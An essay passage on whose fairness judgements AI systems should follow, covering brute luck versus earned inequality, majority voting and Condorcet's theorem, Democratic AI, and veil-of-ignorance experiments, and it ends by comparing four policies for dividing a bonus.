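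Suppose a fair start would have let both children earn $50,000 a year, but poverty has cut Imp Jr.'s earnings to $40,000. If half of every transferred dollar is lost, Little Pru must give up about $6,667 for Imp Jr. to gain $3,333, and both end up with $43,333. They are equal, but each has less than they would have had after an equal childhood. (These figures are invented, and leave out what the direct remedy would cost the Prudents.)

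Shlomi Segall's answer is that undeserved inequality is unfair but undeserved equality is not, so helping the Imprudents does no injustice. Beard thinks this gives too little weight to effort, since it would make equalising the couples acceptable even if they had no children. Beard instead argues that unequal brute luck is unfair in itself, so society should prevent it where possible and compensate for it only where prevention fails. That justifies helping the Imprudents for Imp Jr.'s sake.

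Both answers seem better than leaving Imp Jr. poor to teach the parents a lesson. The puzzle also shows a problem with recording only one source for each inequality, as a developer might. The Prudents earned their money, but the childhood it buys Little Pru is brute luck for her. A system would need information about whose claim is at issue. Freyer and Guenther's experiment suggests that spectators often judge the earner's claim even when somebody else receives the money.

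### What does a majority add?

The strongest reason to follow the majority is that somebody has to choose between these views, and developers have no special authority to do it. Koster and colleagues make this argument for Democratic AI, noting that AI researchers may be biased or unrepresentative. People who must live under a rule also have a claim to help choose it, even if they choose badly.

Majorities can also be better than individuals at judging facts. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is more likely right than wrong, the majority of a large group is more reliable than any one voter. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, that falls to about 16%. A developer who counts votes therefore amplifies shared mistakes, such as the spectators' poor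 grasp of multipliers. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which egalitarians and libertarians dispute.

In *Justice After Identity*, a paper on whether language models can reason impartially, Neuman (2026) treats preferences as evidence about what AI should do, but not as the final standard. Strong public support for a discriminatory policy would not make it just. People who have always received less may also have adapted to oppression and come to think that less is fair, and better information would not necessarily change that judgement.

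### The tyranny of the majority

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour the majority at the minority's expense. They first respond that this danger is less serious in their game because disadvantaged players outnumber advantaged ones, as in real income distributions.

That answer depends on rich players being in the minority. Suppose a random draw gives three players 10 coins each and the fourth only 2, and everyone contributes everything. The fund grows to 51.2 coins. The liberal egalitarian rule pays each player 12.8, while the libertarian rule pays the three rich players 16 each and the poor one 3.2. If the players are self-interested, three of the four would vote for the libertarian rule, although the endowments are as random as before. The AI's training did not include this case. In every training game, either one player started with more than the others or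 all started with the same amount.

Their second answer is that developers could add protections to what the AI maximises. A hard constraint could forbid any rule that leaves someone with fewer than 8 coins. A softer one could subtract a penalty for each coin a player falls short of that minimum. In the example, the libertarian rule wins by three votes to one but leaves the poor player 4.8 coins short, so a penalty of more than about 0.42 votes per coin would reverse the result. Koster and colleagues do not endorse such constraints, and they say there are no straightforward solutions. Whoever sets the minimum or the penalty is making the sort of value judgement that the vote was supposed to keep researchers from making.

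They also reject "AI government". In their view, the AI proposes rules, people choose which rivals it must beat, and elected representatives decide what to adopt. This safeguard protects a minority only if the representatives care about that minority.

### Whose majority, and how well informed?

Most Norwegian spectators equalised gaps caused by a lottery and most Chinese spectators left them alone, so a company with workers in both countries has to choose which majority to follow. If it pools everyone's votes, the larger workforce decides. If it uses each country's own majority, two people doing the same job may receive different shares. The second option is easier to defend when each country's workers share pay only among themselves. If the two groups share one bonus fund, they need a rule that both can accept, and a majority vote will not produce one.

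Another choice is whether to follow voters who have a stake in the outcome or spectators who don't. The people affected have the better claim to decide, but spectators are less likely to favour themselves.

A separate problem is that voters may have the facts wrong. Suppose everyone in the earlier illustrative population, half of them meritocrats, wrongly believes that the better performer won the $6. Only 30% will split it evenly, but 80% will once they learn that a lottery decided. A system that followed their first answer would reject the even split that most of them would choose if they knew what had happened.

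Ratings should not bind an AI system the way elections bind people, even though many voters are misinformed too. Voters know that they are making a collective decision, can hear the other side and can reverse the result later, whereas someone paid to pick the better of two answers has usually not agreed to take part in such a decision. A developer should therefore ask raters to judge cases where the cause of the inequality is known, then apply those judgements to the best evidence about the actual case.

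The developer must not remove views it dislikes and call this correction. A fair way to test whether a judgement depends on missing facts is to give people those facts and ask again. Some of the spectators' weak corrections for luck shrank when they learned the odds, but in *Shallow Meritocracy*, learning how low pay discourages work did not change people's judgements. This second kind of judgement, which persists once people know the facts, should stay in the data, even though Rawls would reject it.

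### Choosing a principle without knowing your position

Under Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, people choose the principles for a society before they know what position they will have in it, so they cannot favour themselves. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tried a small version with 2,508 people recruited online in the United Kingdom.

Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. A random draw gave the players fields with different numbers of trees. The participant, supposedly picked from the group, told the assistant either to help the most disadvantaged players or to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and others did not. The other three players were computer programs, which only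 one of the five studies revealed beforehand.

| Study | Participants | Odds of choosing to help the worst-off, behind the veil compared with knowing one's field |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Written description | 239 | 9.3 times as high |
| 2. Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 times |
| 3. Playable game | 891 | 2.2 times |
| 4. Players knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 times |
| 5. Principles called only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant difference |

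Multiplying the odds by 2.6 would raise an even chance to about 72%. The estimate of 9.3 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the larger studies are a better guide.

After the harvest, participants received a new random field and said which principle they would choose next. In the second study, some people had chosen to help the worst-off and benefited, but would now gain from the other principle. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. The corresponding figures were 29% and 33% for people who had chosen to maximise the harvest and then drew a poor field. This round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping their choice.

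Weidinger and colleagues argue that the veil made people think about fairness, not just about risk. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for their attitudes to risk. This comparison probably overstates the role of fairness, because people gave their explanations after choosing, and "fair" is a natural word for helping the worst-off. The fifth study also gives reason for caution, because the veil had no clear effect when people saw charts of who would get what but no verbal description of the principles.

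The research team ran the paper's replications itself. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers say that the results may differ in other cultures and for other uses of AI, and that the larger question of how to choose values fairly remains open. They had offered only two principles, whereas people in some earlier experiments preferred a mixture that guaranteed a minimum income and otherwise maximized total income.

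Neuman criticizes the veil more generally, arguing that people cannot forget who they are. A rich person who imagines not being rich still reasons with a rich person's experience. This criticism applies less to Weidinger's game, where participants really did not know their field, than to a discussion of national taxes. Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5* concedes that the veil alone can make people ignore the real world, but defends it as a way for them to notice how their own concerns bias them.

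The veil has a bigger drawback for earned inequality, because behind it your source effect is zero if you care only about your own payoff and the split does not affect how hard anyone works. Suppose you will be one of the two workers in the $6 case, with an equal chance of being either, and the value you get from money is its square root. Leaving the split at $6/$0 gives you an expected value of ½√6 + ½√0 ≈ 1.22, and an even split gives you √3 ≈ 1.73. You would choose the even split whether a lottery or a contest will decide the winner, because you do not know who will win either one.

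John Harsanyi, an economist who used the same device before Rawls, concluded that people behind the veil would maximise the average benefit instead of helping the worst-off. The two rules lead to different choices in the costly lottery. With the same square-root values, $4/$1 has an expected value of 1.5 and $2/$2 has 1.41, so Harsanyi's chooser takes $4/$1 and Rawls's takes $2/$2. Neither chooser needs to know how the winner got the money. Nozick similarly objected that people behind the veil can only choose between patterns of outcomes and cannot respect how those outcomes came about.

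Real people may still rely on their views about merit when they choose a principle without knowing their own position. Weidinger and colleagues could not test this, because they assigned fields at random and neither principle rewarded effort. A developer could tell people that the better performer will start with more, hide only who that will be, and see whether they choose differently than when a lottery decides who starts with more.

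### Four policies for a system

The table shows how four possible policies would divide the $6 in the illustrative population. The second row applies the difference principle, and the third sets a floor of $1.

| Policy | After a lottery | After a contest |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority case by case | $3/$3 | $6/$0 |
| Apply one principle | $3/$3 | $3/$3 |
| Follow the majority above a floor | $3/$3 | $5/$1 |
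| Show the disagreement | A person decides, knowing that 80% would equalise | A person decides, knowing that 30% would equalise |

Following the majority case by case preserves the distinction most of these people care about. It works only if the system has information about the source of the inequality. It also leaves the losing worker with nothing after a contest, however close the result was.

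A single principle is more predictable. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* contains one candidate, based on Rawls: any inequality that an AI system affects must bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Weidinger and colleagues point out that the public can understand and debate a principle more easily than a large collection of individual choices. But when applied to a contest, this principle would go against the views of 70% of the illustrative population, many of whom would call the result unfair to the better performer.

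A floor is a compromise between the two. For the $6 it is arbitrary, since nothing about the case makes $1 the right minimum. A floor for food, housing or medical care is much easier to justify because, as Anderson argues, people who have too little of these cannot live as equals, even if their own choices left them without enough.

Showing the disagreement avoids presenting an average as a consensus. Neuman warns that one moderate answer can hide several groups with incompatible values. Participants in a kidney allocation study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), also preferred to involve human experts in allocation decisions. But systems are not yet good at recognising when to withhold a judgement. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that extra training made models express indecision more often, but not in the right cases. A person shown the percentages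 may also just follow the larger one, or their own interest.

A developer can combine these policies. A company that pays thousands of small bonuses cannot ask a manager about each one, but its workers could vote on a rule before anyone knows who will perform best. The rule would include a minimum payment that no vote can remove. The system could then refer a case to a person when nobody knows the source of the gap or when opinion is almost evenly split. For rent or medical help, the system should pay the minimum first, without asking applicants whose fault their trouble was.
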